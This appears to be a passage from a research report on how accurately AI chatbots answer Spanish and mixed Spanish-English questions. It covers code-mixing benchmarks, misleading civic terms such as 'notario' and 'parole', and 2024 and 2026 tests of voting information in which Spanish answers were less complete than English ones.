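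Park and colleagues also asked questions in Spanish and compared the answers with Spanish reference answers. Qwen3.5-27B scored 17.1 in Spanish, compared with 16.6 for English questions in the main experiment. Qwen3.5-9B scored 12.4 in Spanish and 13.1 in English, and Aya Expanse 8B scored 14.8 and 9.3. These are not fair comparisons between the languages, because the two experiments may not have used the same questions and common Spanish words such as "de" can match by chance. But if models do about as well in Spanish alone as in English, they could score lower on mixed questions than in either language.

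In an older paper, *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) tested the same three kinds of question by translating MMLU into French, German, Spanish and Italian. Models did best in English, worse when only the question or only the answer options were translated, and worst when everything was. Chua and colleagues think the remaining English helped.

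They also found that multiple-choice tests can make mixing look more harmful than it is. GPT-4 fell from 81.8% in English to 68.6% when the question and each of its options could be in any of five languages. Models scored lowest when only the correct option was in another language, and scored higher than in English when only one wrong option was. They tended to avoid the option that wasn't in English, whether it was right or wrong. People typing a question into a chatbot don't give it a list of options, so this part of the loss wouldn't affect them.

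Reports that models do better with mixed languages than with English alone also need checking. *Evaluating Multilingual and Code-Switched Alignment in LLMs via Synthetic Natural Language Inference* (2025) describes "surprising gains" when one sentence of a pair is in English and the other is not. Gemma 7B, one of its main examples, scored 32.9% with English and Hindi, which is markedly higher than its score with English alone but about the same as the 33% expected from guessing among the usual three answers.

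### How artificial mixtures differ from real questions

A program mixed the languages in these questions, so low scores may only show that models struggle with odd text. This is less of a concern for Spanish in CodeMixQA, because the rater gave every version at least 4 out of 5 on average and found that nearly all the questions kept their original meaning. However, these ratings are only one person's opinion.

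Mixing languages without regard to grammar also seems to do little extra harm. Mohamed and colleagues compared replacing nouns where grammar allowed it with replacing about 20% of words at random. When they put French words into English questions, the eight models averaged about 56% with either method.

A bigger difference is the amount of mixing. Even in CodeMixQA's Spanish-grammar version, the language changes at 26% of the gaps between words, compared with 2% and 6% in the two collections of recorded speech described earlier. A single English noun in a real question may therefore reduce a model's accuracy less than these tests suggest.

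The choice of English words probably matters more. Immigrants will often use English to name the thing they are asking about, but the programs did not select words on that basis. For example, one CodeMixQA question begins "What posición was Everton in" (what position), and the switched word doesn't help identify the soccer club or the season. An official English term could point a model to the right country and agency, which would make real mixed questions easier than artificial ones.

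Questions that bilingual people write themselves could also be harder for models than those written by GPT-5.2 and Claude, which use correct spelling and accents. People typing on a phone often don't. When Lin and colleagues tested African American English, scores fell more when speakers of the dialect rewrote the questions than when a program inserted features of the dialect. The same could be true of Spanish–English mixing, but no published test appears to compare a program's mixtures with questions that bilingual people wrote because they wanted an answer.

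Sterner and Teufel (2025), in *Minimal Pair-Based Evaluation of Code-Switching*, used real mixed-language sentences from Twitter. They paired each sentence with a copy in which software had translated one word next to a switch between languages. In one pair, the original is "si mi prima también walk around central park" (the Spanish means "yes, my cousin also"), and the copy has "camina" instead of "walk". They then recorded which version each model gave the higher probability. A model that has learned how bilinguals mix languages should usually give the original the higher probability.

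Llama 3.1 405B gave the original the higher probability in 75.9% of the 860 Spanish–English pairs, and the smallest Llama model did so in 64.1%. Guessing would give 50%. A bilingual student who judged 201 of the pairs picked the original 85.1% of the time. The largest model had evidently learned a good deal about how people mix Spanish and English, but less than the student knew.

Sterner and Teufel excluded any switch with a noun on either side, so the pairs leave out the switches that matter most here, such as "mi appointment" and "mi green card". Their software also made mistakes. When one of them checked 100 of the German–English pairs, 16 had no real mixing or no clear meaning, and in about a quarter of the others it was possible to tell which sentence had been altered. Assigning a sentence a low probability is also different from misunderstanding it. A model could give "camina around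 central park" the higher probability and still correctly answer a question about the cousin's walk.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

Most of the models in these tests were old by late 2026, and there is reason to expect newer ones to do better. In the French experiment, the two largest models scored only one or two points lower on French questions with English nouns than on English questions, while the smaller ones scored two to nine points lower. The gap also shrinks when a test is easy for the model. GPT-4o got more than 90% of the math problems right in both the English and mixed versions, and a better model would have even less room for a difference. Models may already be accurate enough to leave little room for a difference on simple questions with stable answers, such as whether a permanent resident can vote in a federal election.

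Newer models do not always handle mixed questions better, however. GPT-OSS 120B came out a few months after GPT-4.1, but it scored 17% lower on CodeMixQA's Spanish-English questions than in English, while GPT-4.1 scored 5% lower. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was one of the newest models Park and colleagues tested, and its score fell from 21.4 in English to 13.5 on mixed questions that used the other language's grammar. DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, which they also tested, all did best in English, next best on mixed questions and worst in the other language alone. Park and colleagues switched off the Qwen models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, so those models might have done better in normal use.

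The most recent result comes from *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (October 2026), which reports that GPT-5 mini's scores varied by at most 5% between different ways of mixing Romanian with other languages. Some other models' scores varied more. This doesn't show that GPT-5 mini handled mixed text as well as plain Romanian, because every kind of mixing could have affected its scores equally.

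None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026. If those models still answer mixed-language questions less accurately, it will probably be on obscure or local facts, such as the fee at one county office, because questions about such facts are more like those in CodeMixQA than like school math. Many chatbots now look these facts up, but search can also be less accurate when languages are mixed. *Code-Switching Information Retrieval* (2026) reports drops of about 5 and 10 points for two search models on text that mixes Spanish and English.

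## Which American civic terms mislead when asked about in Spanish?

The riskiest civic terms are familiar Spanish words that mean something else in the user's home country, such as "notario". Others cause trouble because they have several regional names, because their everyday name differs from the official one, or because they name a procedure that exists only in the United States. Official Spanish glossaries contain examples of all these problems, and US agencies often solve them in different ways. There is much less evidence that chatbots give wrong answers because of these terms.

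### "Notario" and other names shared by different offices

In many Spanish-speaking countries, "notarios" are "powerful attorneys with special legal credentials", according to *Common Scams*, a warning page from USCIS, the federal agency that handles immigration applications. In the United States, a notary public is someone a state government appoints to witness signatures and administer oaths. According to a January 2021 copy of the page, legal advice about immigration may come only from a lawyer or from an accredited representative who works for an organization recognized by the Justice Department.

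Someone in Houston who asks "¿un notario me puede ayudar con mi asilo?" (can a notario help me with my asylum case?) may be looking for a lawyer, because that is what the word means in their home country. They may have seen "notario" on a shop sign and want to know whether to go in. Or they may need someone to witness their signature on a sworn statement, which a US notary can do.

A chatbot that describes a notario as a highly qualified lawyer is right about Mexico City, but the answer could lead a user in Houston to a scam. "Never go to a notario" is also a poor answer, because people have legitimate reasons to see one, such as signing a power of attorney. A 2008 copy of *Social Security Terminology*, the Social Security Administration's English–Spanish wordbank, translates that term as "poder notarial". A good reply would explain what a US notary can do and who may give legal advice, which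 would help the user whatever they meant by "notario".

The wrong kind of help can do far more harm than the loss of a fee. Public Counsel, a legal aid organization, describes notarios who take the money and disappear, or who file meritless applications that put their clients at risk of deportation. Others fill in forms so badly that clients lose immigration benefits or can't get relief later. Thomassaint Joseph (2025) points out in *How to Report and Prevent Notario Fraud in Immigration Cases* that even a small mistake can lead to deportation.

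*Fraudsters Target Immigrants Seeking Legal Help* (Campos and Blaisdell, 2025) reports that immigrants in Illinois have lost thousands of dollars to notarios and other impostors, and puts national losses at $1.2 million or more. The true total could be much higher, since people who fear deportation have a strong reason not to report fraud. Advocates say the problem is getting worse and want new laws against it, according to *Notario fraud is a longstanding problem in immigrant communities* (Barajas, 2026).

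A Federal Trade Commission booklet for immigrants advises readers not to go to a "notario, notario público, or notary public" for immigration help. The State of Connecticut's *Notario Fraud* recommends asking for a person's credentials and checking whether they have a license. The Delaware Attorney General's *Notario Fraud* (2025) directs readers to an immigration lawyers' association and to the Justice Department's list of accredited representatives. A chatbot would be more useful if it included both links in every answer about notarios instead of only giving a warning.

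"Licenciado" causes similar confusion. In Mexico it is a title for university graduates and a common way to address a lawyer. Montgomery County's *Immigration and Notario Fraud* reports that Maryland's attorney general warns about people who use it to mislead immigrants. Yet the Social Security Administration wordbank translates "attorney" as "abogado, licenciado" and "notary" as "notario". A model that copies an official translation could therefore use the same words that scammers rely on.

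Some public institutions share a name too. Mexico's "Seguro Social" runs hospitals and pays pensions, while US Social Security mainly pays retirement, survivor and disability benefits. A Mexican immigrant who asks whether "el Seguro" will cover an operation may have the wrong agency in mind. A correct answer about Social Security payments wouldn't help unless it also mentioned Medicare or Medicaid, the main public health insurance programs.

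### Several Spanish words for one thing

A ballot is a "boleta" in Mexico, a "papeleta" in Puerto Rico and often a "tarjetón" in Colombia. US election offices also use different words. The federal Election Assistance Commission's *Glosario de terminología electoral* uses "papeleta de votación". The Oregon Secretary of State's *Glosario de Términos Electorales* (2025) uses "boleta", as does *Spanish* (2024), a glossary from Yakima County, Washington, that marks the word as mandatory. iCivics' *Elections Glossary* (2026) translates "absentee ballot" as "boleta por correo" but defines it as a kind of "papeleta".

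A capable model will probably recognize all these words when the rest of the question is about voting, but its reply could still confuse someone. A voter in Yakima who reads about a "papeleta" in the reply and then gets a "boleta" in the mail might wonder whether a second document is missing.

"Absentee ballot" is harder because its English meaning also varies. According to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission glossary, some places use it for voting by mail and others for early voting. "Boleta por correo" (ballot by mail) keeps only the first meaning. The glossary's advice to check with state and local officials when their terms differ from its own is also sensible for chatbots.

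Agencies sometimes vary a term by region on purpose. The Executive Office for Immigration Review is the part of the Justice Department that runs the immigration courts. Its *Immigration Court Terminology* translates "attorney general" as "Procurador General" for Mexico, "Ministro de Justicia" for the rest of Latin America, and "Fiscal General" with no country specified. The Social Security Administration wordbank has separate terms for Puerto Rico, where the IRS is the "Servicio de Rentas Internas" and an employer filing taxes is a "patrono".

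The same wordbank gives both "audiencia" and "vista" for a hearing before a judge. "Vista" is the usual legal word in Puerto Rico, but it also means eyesight. A Puerto Rican appealing a disability decision could write "tengo un problema con la vista" and mean either a problem with the hearing date or poor vision. A model that misinterpreted the sentence might give instructions for documenting an eye condition to someone about to miss a hearing.

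### Procedures that exist only in the United States

Some US procedures have no close equivalent elsewhere, so translators have to describe them. Withholding of removal, for example, protects someone from deportation to a country where they would probably face persecution, but it doesn't lead to a green card. The Executive Office for Immigration Review glossary gives four translations of the term, including "retención de expulsión" and "aplazamiento de expulsión".

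"Aplazamiento" normally means a postponement, and the glossary also uses it for a continuance, when a judge moves a hearing to a later date. Someone who writes "el juez me dio un aplazamiento" (the judge gave me an aplazamiento) probably has a new hearing date and still has to prepare for it, but they may have won lasting protection, in which case they need to know that leaving the country could be dangerous.

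The glossary's translations of "cancellation of removal proceedings" also differ in meaning. "Proceso de cancelación de expulsión" is a process for canceling someone's deportation, through which some long-term residents can get a green card. "Cancelación del proceso de expulsión" suggests that the court has canceled the case, which may leave the person's immigration status unchanged.

The glossary has no date, but it refers to the INS, an immigration agency that closed in 2003. It was posted on LEP.gov, which the Justice Department suspended in 2025. The glossary is good evidence of the choices court translators faced, but it may not reflect the terms immigration courts prefer today.

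For some programs, the simplest solution is to keep the English name. The Social Security Administration wordbank leaves "Medicaid" unchanged. A user who mixes languages and asks "¿califico para Medicaid?" names the program precisely, while someone who asks entirely in Spanish about "el seguro del gobierno" (government insurance) could mean Medicaid, Medicare or a subsidized private plan.

### Everyday words and official translations

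People often ask about a benefit by a name that no longer heads its official page. Food stamps became the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, or SNAP, in 2008. The Social Security Administration wordbank lists "cupones de alimento" and "estampillas de alimento" for food stamps, and many Spanish speakers just say "estampillas", which also means postage stamps. Most people call a work permit a "permiso de trabajo", but the Executive Office for Immigration Review glossary uses "documento de autorización de empleo". Health insurance, called "aseguranza" in the Houston example, is "seguro de salud" in the wordbank.

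Differences between official and everyday names should be easy for a large model, since many web pages use both together. USCIS, for example, writes "Employment Authorization Document (work permit)". The differences may cause more trouble for a search tool that looks for exact words in a benefits office's documents.

Agencies disagree about some English-influenced words. The immigration court glossary has "DO NOT USE" beside "aplicación" for an application, "convicción" for a criminal conviction and "someter" for submitting documents. But the Social Security Administration wordbank translates "file an application" as "someter una solicitud". An immigrant could learn "someter" from one federal agency's letters and be told by an interpreter at another that it is wrong. The glossary also rejects "aplicación" for an application, although most respondents in Moreno-Fernández's survey said they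 used it that way.

"Convicción" matters most of the three. In standard Spanish it means a firmly held belief, while a criminal conviction is a "condena". An asylum seeker who writes "tengo convicciones" could mean political or religious beliefs, which may support the claim, or a criminal record, which may defeat it. Context will often make the meaning clear, as in "tengo una convicción por DUI" (driving under the influence). If it doesn't, a model should check which meaning the user intends before discussing eligibility.

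The Social Security Administration's *Spanish Notices* (2025) tells staff to "translate concepts, not words", use terms from the agency's wordbank, and write at a sixth- to eighth-grade reading level. These rules can conflict, because the approved term isn't always the one a reader with little schooling knows.

A glossary of unemployment insurance terms described by Digital Government Hub was tested in full with Spanish speakers who have limited English, to check that they could read and understand it. Such testing is better evidence of clarity than a translator's judgment. But a person who understands "seguro de desempleo" (unemployment insurance) when they read it may still type "el desempleo" or "unemployment" when they need it, so a model must also recognize words that a glossary would leave out.

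### The two meanings of "parole"

In criminal law, parole is supervised release from prison, and the usual Spanish translation is "libertad condicional". In immigration law, parole is official permission to enter and stay in the United States temporarily without formal admission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Immigration Parole* (2025). Someone with immigration parole may never have been arrested.

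Organizations translate the immigration meaning of "parole" in at least three ways. The Executive Office for Immigration Review glossary gives "permiso de entrada condicional al país" (conditional permission to enter the country). Global Refuge (2025), an aid organization, uses "permiso de permanencia temporal" (temporary permission to stay). The International Rescue Committee's *¿Qué es la libertad condicional de CBP One?* (2025), a flyer about people who entered with appointments made on a government app, uses "libertad condicional", which is also the term for parole from prison.

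Some writers translate "parole" in more than one way. In a single article, La Nación (2025), an Argentine newspaper, calls parole for international entrepreneurs "libertad condicional" and humanitarian parole a "permiso de permanencia" (permission to stay). The Social Security Administration wordbank includes only the criminal meaning, with "libertad condicional" for parole and "preso en libertad condicionada" (a prisoner on conditional release) for a parolee.

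A Venezuelan who has read the flyer might ask "estoy en libertad condicional, ¿puedo trabajar?" (I'm on parole; can I work?). A model that interprets this as criminal parole might recommend talking to a parole officer, whom the user doesn't have, when the useful answer would be about applying for a work permit. The opposite mistake is just as possible. A permanent resident who really is on parole from prison needs to know that a criminal record can affect their immigration status, and an answer about humanitarian parole would leave that out.

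Using the English word "parole" in a Spanish sentence probably helps. The International Rescue Committee says the status is "mejor conocido como parole" (better known as parole), and Global Refuge also keeps the English word. In English, "I'm on parole" usually suggests a criminal sentence, but "tengo parole" (I have parole) almost certainly refers to immigration. So the mixed question could be clearer than the same question in either language alone. Nobody seems to have tested whether models answer the mixed question better.

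### Tests on health and law

The best recent models can be as accurate in Spanish as in English on medical exams. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), GPT-6 Sol answered 171 of 172 exam questions correctly in each language. Several other models shared its one mismatch with the answer key, on a 2011–2012 question about preventing hip fractures, so the key may be wrong or out of date. The smaller GPT-6 Luna got 168 right in both languages, and Microsoft-Decision-1 got 151 in Spanish and 148 in English.

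This is strong evidence against a general weakness in medical Spanish, at least for these models and this specialty. But exam writers use standard terms and include the details needed to choose an answer. A patient might write "me duelen las coyunturas" (my joints hurt), using an everyday word instead of the textbook "articulaciones", and leave out how long the pain has lasted or which medicines they take. The exam doesn't test how well a model handles everyday words or missing details.

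In 1980 a Cuban family in Florida described 18-year-old Willie Ramirez as "intoxicado", meaning that something he ate had made him sick. Hospital staff took it to mean "intoxicated" and treated him for a drug overdose. He actually had bleeding in his brain, and he was left quadriplegic. A current model would very likely know both meanings of "intoxicado", but the case shows that misunderstanding one familiar-looking word can cause serious harm.

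The most informative recent comparison of languages on legal questions is between English and Arabic. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) compares models' answers to questions in both languages about two privacy laws, the European Union's GDPR and Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law. The table gives accuracy first by the language of the question and then by the law it was about.

| Model | English questions | Arabic questions | EU law | Saudi law |
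|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 63% | 58% | 89% | 29% |
| GPT-OSS | 55% | 64% | 91% | 32% |
| Gemini | 76% | 65% | 93% | 46% |

The models' scores depended far more on whether a question concerned Saudi or EU law than on whether it was asked in Arabic or English. On average, they scored about 55 percentage points lower on Saudi law than on EU law, but only about two points lower in Arabic than in English. They also invented citations in 38–53% of answers about Saudi law, compared with 0–8% for EU law. Gemini did 11 points worse in Arabic, and the sample was too small to rule out a real language effect for that model.

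If the same is true of Spanish, a model should answer a question about federal immigration law about as well in Spanish as in English, because so much has been written about that law. But the model might treat the question as one about another country, as with "notario", or the answer might depend on rules that few people have written about, such as how one county processes SNAP applications. Asking in English would solve the first problem more often than the second.

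Most of the evidence on how models answer legal questions in Spanish is about other countries' law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models reliably gave answers that sounded responsive but were frequently wrong. It also cites a review that found no dedicated Spanish-language set of legal test questions for Latin America. The error rates for Colombian law don't carry over to US asylum law, but an immigrant reading a fluent, relevant answer in Spanish still has no easy way to tell whether it is wrong.

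### Translation errors in asylum cases, and harm from chatbots

Asylum applications have to be in English, so many applicants depend on a translation they can't check. In 2023 Respond Crisis Translation, a network that translates for migrants, reportedly described a case in which a translation tool turned "mi jefe" into "my boss" when the applicant was using Mexican slang for her father. An official reading the English could mistake a claim about abuse at home for one about trouble at work. The tool was older than today's chatbots, which use more context, and one case can't show how often such errors happen.

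No published test seems to compare a model's answers to questions about immigration, SNAP, Medicaid or health that differ only in the regional Spanish term. So nobody knows how often a model would give a worse answer when a question uses "vista" instead of "audiencia", or how often it would mistake immigration parole for a prison sentence.

The documented harm so far comes from people who exploit the word "notario", from human misunderstanding in a hospital, and from machine translation in asylum cases. Chatbots could plausibly cause similar harm, especially when a user doesn't name a US state or agency, but there appears to be no published case of a chatbot sending someone to a fraudulent notario. Such a case would be hard to find because the victim would probably report the notario without mentioning the chatbot.

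## How accurate are answers about US elections in Spanish?

Researchers have compared models' English and Spanish answers more directly on voting than on any other civic subject, and the Spanish answers were worse. In June 2026, six models gave accurate and complete answers to 71% of ordinary voting questions in English and to 55% of nearly identical questions in Spanish. Most of the additional failures in Spanish were missing details, such as a deadline, rather than false statements. The comparison used standard Spanish and did not test other kinds of Spanish.

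### The 2024 test in Arizona

The first well-known test came out in the week before the 2024 presidential election. Factchequeado, which fact-checks claims that circulate among Latinos in the United States, ran it with the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and a lab at the Institute for Advanced Study. They wrote 25 questions that an Arizona voter might ask and put them to five models in English and Spanish, which produced 250 answers. According to Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish*, 52% of the Spanish answers contained inaccurate information, compared with 43% of the English ones.

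The difference is about 11 answers out of 125 in each language, so it could be partly luck. The grading was also strict, since one false statement or broken link was enough to mark an answer inaccurate. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were about as accurate in Spanish as in English. Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 and Mixtral 8x7B had the widest gaps between the two languages. Llama 3 got nearly two-thirds of its answers wrong in Spanish and about half in English, according to The Star's *Voting rights groups worry AI models are generating inaccurate and misleading responses* (2024). Developers have since replaced all five models, so these percentages are mainly of historical interest.

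When asked in Spanish, the models sometimes answered as if the user might be voting in another country. One question was "What does it mean if I'm a federal only voter?" In Arizona, a federal-only voter is someone who hasn't given the state proof of citizenship, usually because they registered with a form that didn't require it. They can vote for president and Congress but not in state or local races. When the researchers asked the question in Spanish, Llama 3 described how voting works in Mexico. Claude referred the user to the election authorities in "your country or region", with Mexico and Venezuela as examples.

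When asked in English, both models at least answered about the United States, but they were still wrong. Llama 3 described federal-only voters as residents of territories such as Puerto Rico and Guam, but those residents can't vote for president. Claude described them as people who had recently moved to a new state.

The question doesn't mention Arizona or the United States, so the models seem to have guessed the country from the language. The word "notario" carries the same risk, but here the confusion didn't come from a single word. Proof News reports that the models often answered Spanish questions with information about elections in Latin America or Spain. Two Spanish answers contained a working link to a trusted source, but both links led to a website in English, which is little use to someone who asked in Spanish because they can't read English well.

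### Six models and ten states in 2026

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation, ran a much larger test in June 2026, described in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026). For each of ten states, the researchers wrote 15 ordinary questions about voting and five based on a false or misleading claim. Six models answered every question once in English and once in Spanish, for a total of 2,400 answers. The researchers used the models each company offers for free, turned on web search and set the location to the relevant state.

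They compiled a full answer to each ordinary question from official sources, including deadlines, exceptions and upcoming changes. They then sorted the models' answers into four main grades: accurate and complete, incomplete, outdated, and inaccurate. An answer was "incomplete" if its main point was correct but a voter who followed it could still have a ballot rejected, miss a deadline or be turned away.

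In Spanish, 55% of answers were accurate and complete, compared with 71% in English. Outdated or inaccurate answers made up 18% of answers in Spanish and 12% in English, which accounts for about six points of the 16-point gap. Incomplete or unclear answers account for the other ten or so points, about 64% of the gap.

| Model | Accurate and complete, English | Accurate and complete, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
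| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 60–64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | about 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | about 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |

(The Spanish figures for Gemini, Grok and Sonnet are calculated from other results in the study.)

Every model did worse in Spanish, but the choice of model mattered more than the language. GPT-5.5 did better in Spanish than four of the other five did in English. A model that did well in English did not always do well in Spanish. Gemini was close to GPT-5.5 in English, but in Spanish it was only about as good as Sonnet and DeepSeek were in English. Someone who picks a chatbot because English-speaking friends find it reliable could get less reliable answers in Spanish.

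The gap between English and Spanish answers also varied by state. In Minnesota, 77% of English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 50% of Spanish answers. In Pennsylvania, which had the best English results, the figures were 82% and 57%. The gap wasn't strongly related to the share of a state's residents who speak Spanish.

Some serious errors had little to do with Spanish. If the signature on an Arizona mail ballot doesn't match the one on file, the voter has a few days to confirm that it is theirs. Every model except Gemini gave the outdated deadline of five business days after Election Day. The 2026 deadline was five calendar days, so a voter who relied on the outdated answer could have been two days late. Muse Spark twice gave the election date as November 4 instead of November 3.

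### What the Spanish answers left out

The Spanish answers usually had the right core information. But some left out deadlines, even when the user had asked how to vote, or didn't list all the accepted identity documents or ways to register. Others didn't mention that a voter without the required identification may be able to cast a provisional ballot, which officials set aside and count if they can confirm that the person is eligible. A voter who doesn't know this might leave without voting.

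The models did particularly badly when asked "¿Puedo votar por correo?" (can I vote by mail?) followed by the name of the state. Only 42% of the Spanish answers were accurate and complete, 35 percentage points fewer than in English. Muse Spark gave a complete answer for only one state, Arizona, and DeepSeek for only two, Colorado and Michigan. A useful answer needs to include the conditions for voting by mail. In Texas, for example, most people under 65 need a particular reason, such as illness or being away from their county.

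Part of that 35-point difference may come from the wording of the questions. For Michigan and Pennsylvania, the English question also asked whether voters have to keep requesting a mail ballot. The Spanish one didn't, so models answering it could only give that detail unprompted.

Literal translation made some answers unclear or misleading. De la Fuente and colleagues found answers that confused polling places with the county election office, and others that mixed up officials' titles. The first error could send a voter to an office that has no voting booths. The official glossaries disagree even on the word for "ballot", so they don't give models a settled vocabulary to copy.

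It is not clear why the models omitted more in Spanish. The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones, but Spanish usually takes more words to say the same thing, so answers of equal length can still contain less information. De la Fuente has suggested that there are fewer sources in Spanish, according to a summary of press coverage by ISD (2026). In the study, the mix of government, nonprofit and commercial sources was about the same in both languages, but that doesn't rule out her explanation, because a state's Spanish page can have less detail than its English one.

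Answers without sources were much worse. Only a third were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish were. The models had probably not searched the web before writing them.

Models also left out information that they could find when asked about it directly. Utah asks people who vote by mail to write four digits from an identity document on the ballot envelope, but in 2026 officials could check the signature instead if the digits were missing. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, ten of the 12 answers in the two languages mentioned the signature check. On three broader questions about voting by mail, only nine of 36 answers mentioned the digits, and four of those nine explained the signature check. A user can get a better answer by asking a narrower question, but a first-time voter is unlikely to know which question to ask.

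de la Fuente and colleagues argue that because the gap comes mostly from omission and not from a lack of knowledge, it probably won't close on its own as models improve. They want developers to check separately that answers in other languages are as complete as those in English. The recommendation is sensible, but the prediction is less certain. GPT-5.5 was the best model in English and also had the smallest gap, which is what one would expect if general improvement did help. Gemini's large gap points the other way.

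### Why the gap nearly vanished for false claims

The other part of the study used leading questions, such as "Can a voting machine flip my vote in Minnesota?" The models rejected the false or misleading claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. They endorsed it in four of the 300 English answers and seven of the 300 Spanish ones. Muse Spark, however, rejected more claims in Spanish (82%) than in English (76%).

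Journalists and fact-checkers have written a lot about claims like these, especially those about the 2020 election, so the models had plenty of text to draw on. They were less reliable on vaguer concerns. Five of the six models failed to reject a claim about "ballot harvesting" (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina.

The grading probably also hid some of the difference. An answer passed if it clearly rejected one claim, even if it left out a deadline or an exception. The Spanish answers were also worse on other measures. They directed users to official sources 69% of the time, compared with 81% in English, and about one in six had no links, compared with about 3% in English. New false claims were rare, at roughly 2% of answers, but appeared twice as often in Spanish.

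Models that reject old rumors may still repeat new ones. In October 2026 someone published a fake video that accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A rumor that spreads mainly in Spanish could be even harder for a model to reject if few fact-checkers have covered it in that language.

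### How solid is the 16-point gap?

The overall gap is too large to be luck. It is based on 900 answers to ordinary questions in each language, and all six models did worse in Spanish. The results for individual models are less certain because each model answered each question only once per language. GPT-5.5's seven-point drop amounts to 11 answers out of 150, and a second run might produce a noticeably larger or smaller drop.

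Grading is a bigger source of doubt, since people can disagree about which details a voter needs. A language model first flagged possible errors and omissions in the answers to ordinary questions, and seven analysts then assigned the grades. The analysts later reread 300 answers from the questions where the English and Spanish grades differed most, this time side by side. That check should have caught many unfairly low grades for Spanish answers. A language model graded the answers to questions with false premises. Analysts checked 5% of those grades and judged 92–100% of them correct.

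The Spanish and English questions don't match exactly. Seven of the 150 ordinary Spanish questions lack a follow-up that the English version includes. For example, the researchers asked "Does Michigan have voter ID? What forms of ID are accepted?" in English, but only "¿Michigan tiene identificación de votante?" in Spanish. Two more Spanish questions leave out the state named in the English version. If the analysts compared both answers with the same full reference answer, a Spanish answer could have lost its top grade for omitting something the user hadn't asked about.

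This can't explain the whole gap. In the worst case, the models would have answered all nine of those questions perfectly in English and none of them completely in Spanish:

9 / 150 = 6 percentage points

At least ten of the 16 points must therefore come from the other questions.

ISD tested five of the six models through APIs, the connections that software developers use, rather than the apps that voters use. Apps can have extra instructions, election banners and information about the user, so their answers might be better or worse. Analysts typed the questions for the sixth model, Muse Spark, into Meta's chatbot by hand, so its scores aren't strictly comparable with the others. ISD also chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or past controversies, where outdated answers are more likely. A test of all 50 states would probably give better scores in both languages, though the gap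 between them might not shrink.

### What the questions didn't test

The Spanish questions are in standard Spanish, with accents and opening question marks. They use "boleta" for a ballot, so they don't show how the models would respond to a Puerto Rican in Orlando who writes "papeleta". A few contain an English term, such as "motor voter" (a system for registering people when they deal with the driver's license office), but the researchers didn't compare them with versions entirely in Spanish. The study therefore doesn't measure how dialect or mixing languages affects accuracy.

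Nearly all the questions in the 2026 test name a state, and the researchers also set the location, so the models were unlikely to repeat the mistake Llama 3 made with the federal-only voter. Real users often write questions like "¿hasta cuándo me puedo registrar?" (how long do I have to register?) and expect the chatbot to know where they are. If the app doesn't have their location, the chatbot could give another state's deadline or describe another country's elections. The test may therefore understate wrong-country errors, and it can't show whether newer models have stopped making them.

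The study also provides little information about eligibility, which matters most to immigrants. None of the ordinary questions asks whether a permanent resident can vote, and several begin with "I'm a US citizen" or identify the user as a voter. But for nearly every state, the researchers used a version of "Me mudé a Arizona hace poco, ¿puedo registrarme para votar aquí?" (I moved to Arizona recently; can I register to vote here?), which someone with a green card could easily ask. An answer that covered addresses and deadlines but omitted citizenship could lead them to commit a crime. The study doesn't report how often the models left citizenship out.

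### Changes before the November 2026 election

Before the 2024 test, OpenAI and Anthropic had said they would direct users to voting information sites, but none of their models' answers in the test did so. Anthropic responded that it had adjusted its systems so that more questions in Spanish would trigger a pop-up linking to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voter information service. The pop-up appears in the app, so a test through an API could miss it.

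For the 2026 midterms, Anthropic again used a banner that links to TurboVote. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that when people asked about the midterms, Opus 4.7 searched the web 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 95% of the time. The example questions are all in English, and there are no separate figures for Spanish. Web search also isn't enough on its own, since Sonnet 4.6 had it available in ISD's test and still gave complete answers to only about half the Spanish questions.

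In September, Google announced that it had added polling locations, registration deadlines and other official data to Search and the Gemini app (Richardson, 2026, *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*). The announcement doesn't mention Spanish.

OpenAI made the most specific commitment. According to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), by October 20 ChatGPT was using voting information from Democracy Works, the nonprofit behind TurboVote, "across languages". Democracy Works compiles deadlines, voting locations and other requirements with state and local officials and updates them as they change, which could help with both outdated answers and missing deadlines. ISD collected its data four months earlier, so its results for GPT-5.5 don't reflect the change. OpenAI hasn't published figures on how accurate the Spanish answers have been since.

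Two tests nearer the election don't appear to have published separate results for Spanish. In October 2026, researchers tested seven chatbots and found that 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate and that 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarizes an NPR story. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three voting questions and ChatGPT to one in ten, though Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of the findings. Wilkins's *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (2026) reports that a separate review of 3,000 voter guides written by chatbots found error rates as high as 48%.

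A test in English suggests that models can stop making factual errors and still omit information voters need. *AI and Elections* (2026), by States United, a group that works to protect elections, reports that 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers contained a factual error in autumn 2025 and none did in early 2026, although the second round used different questions and fewer states. In that round, ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of its answers and left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor. If Spanish answers change in the same way, a test that counts only false statements could show the gap between the languages closing while Spanish speakers still miss deadlines.

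## Do models treat people differently because of how they write?

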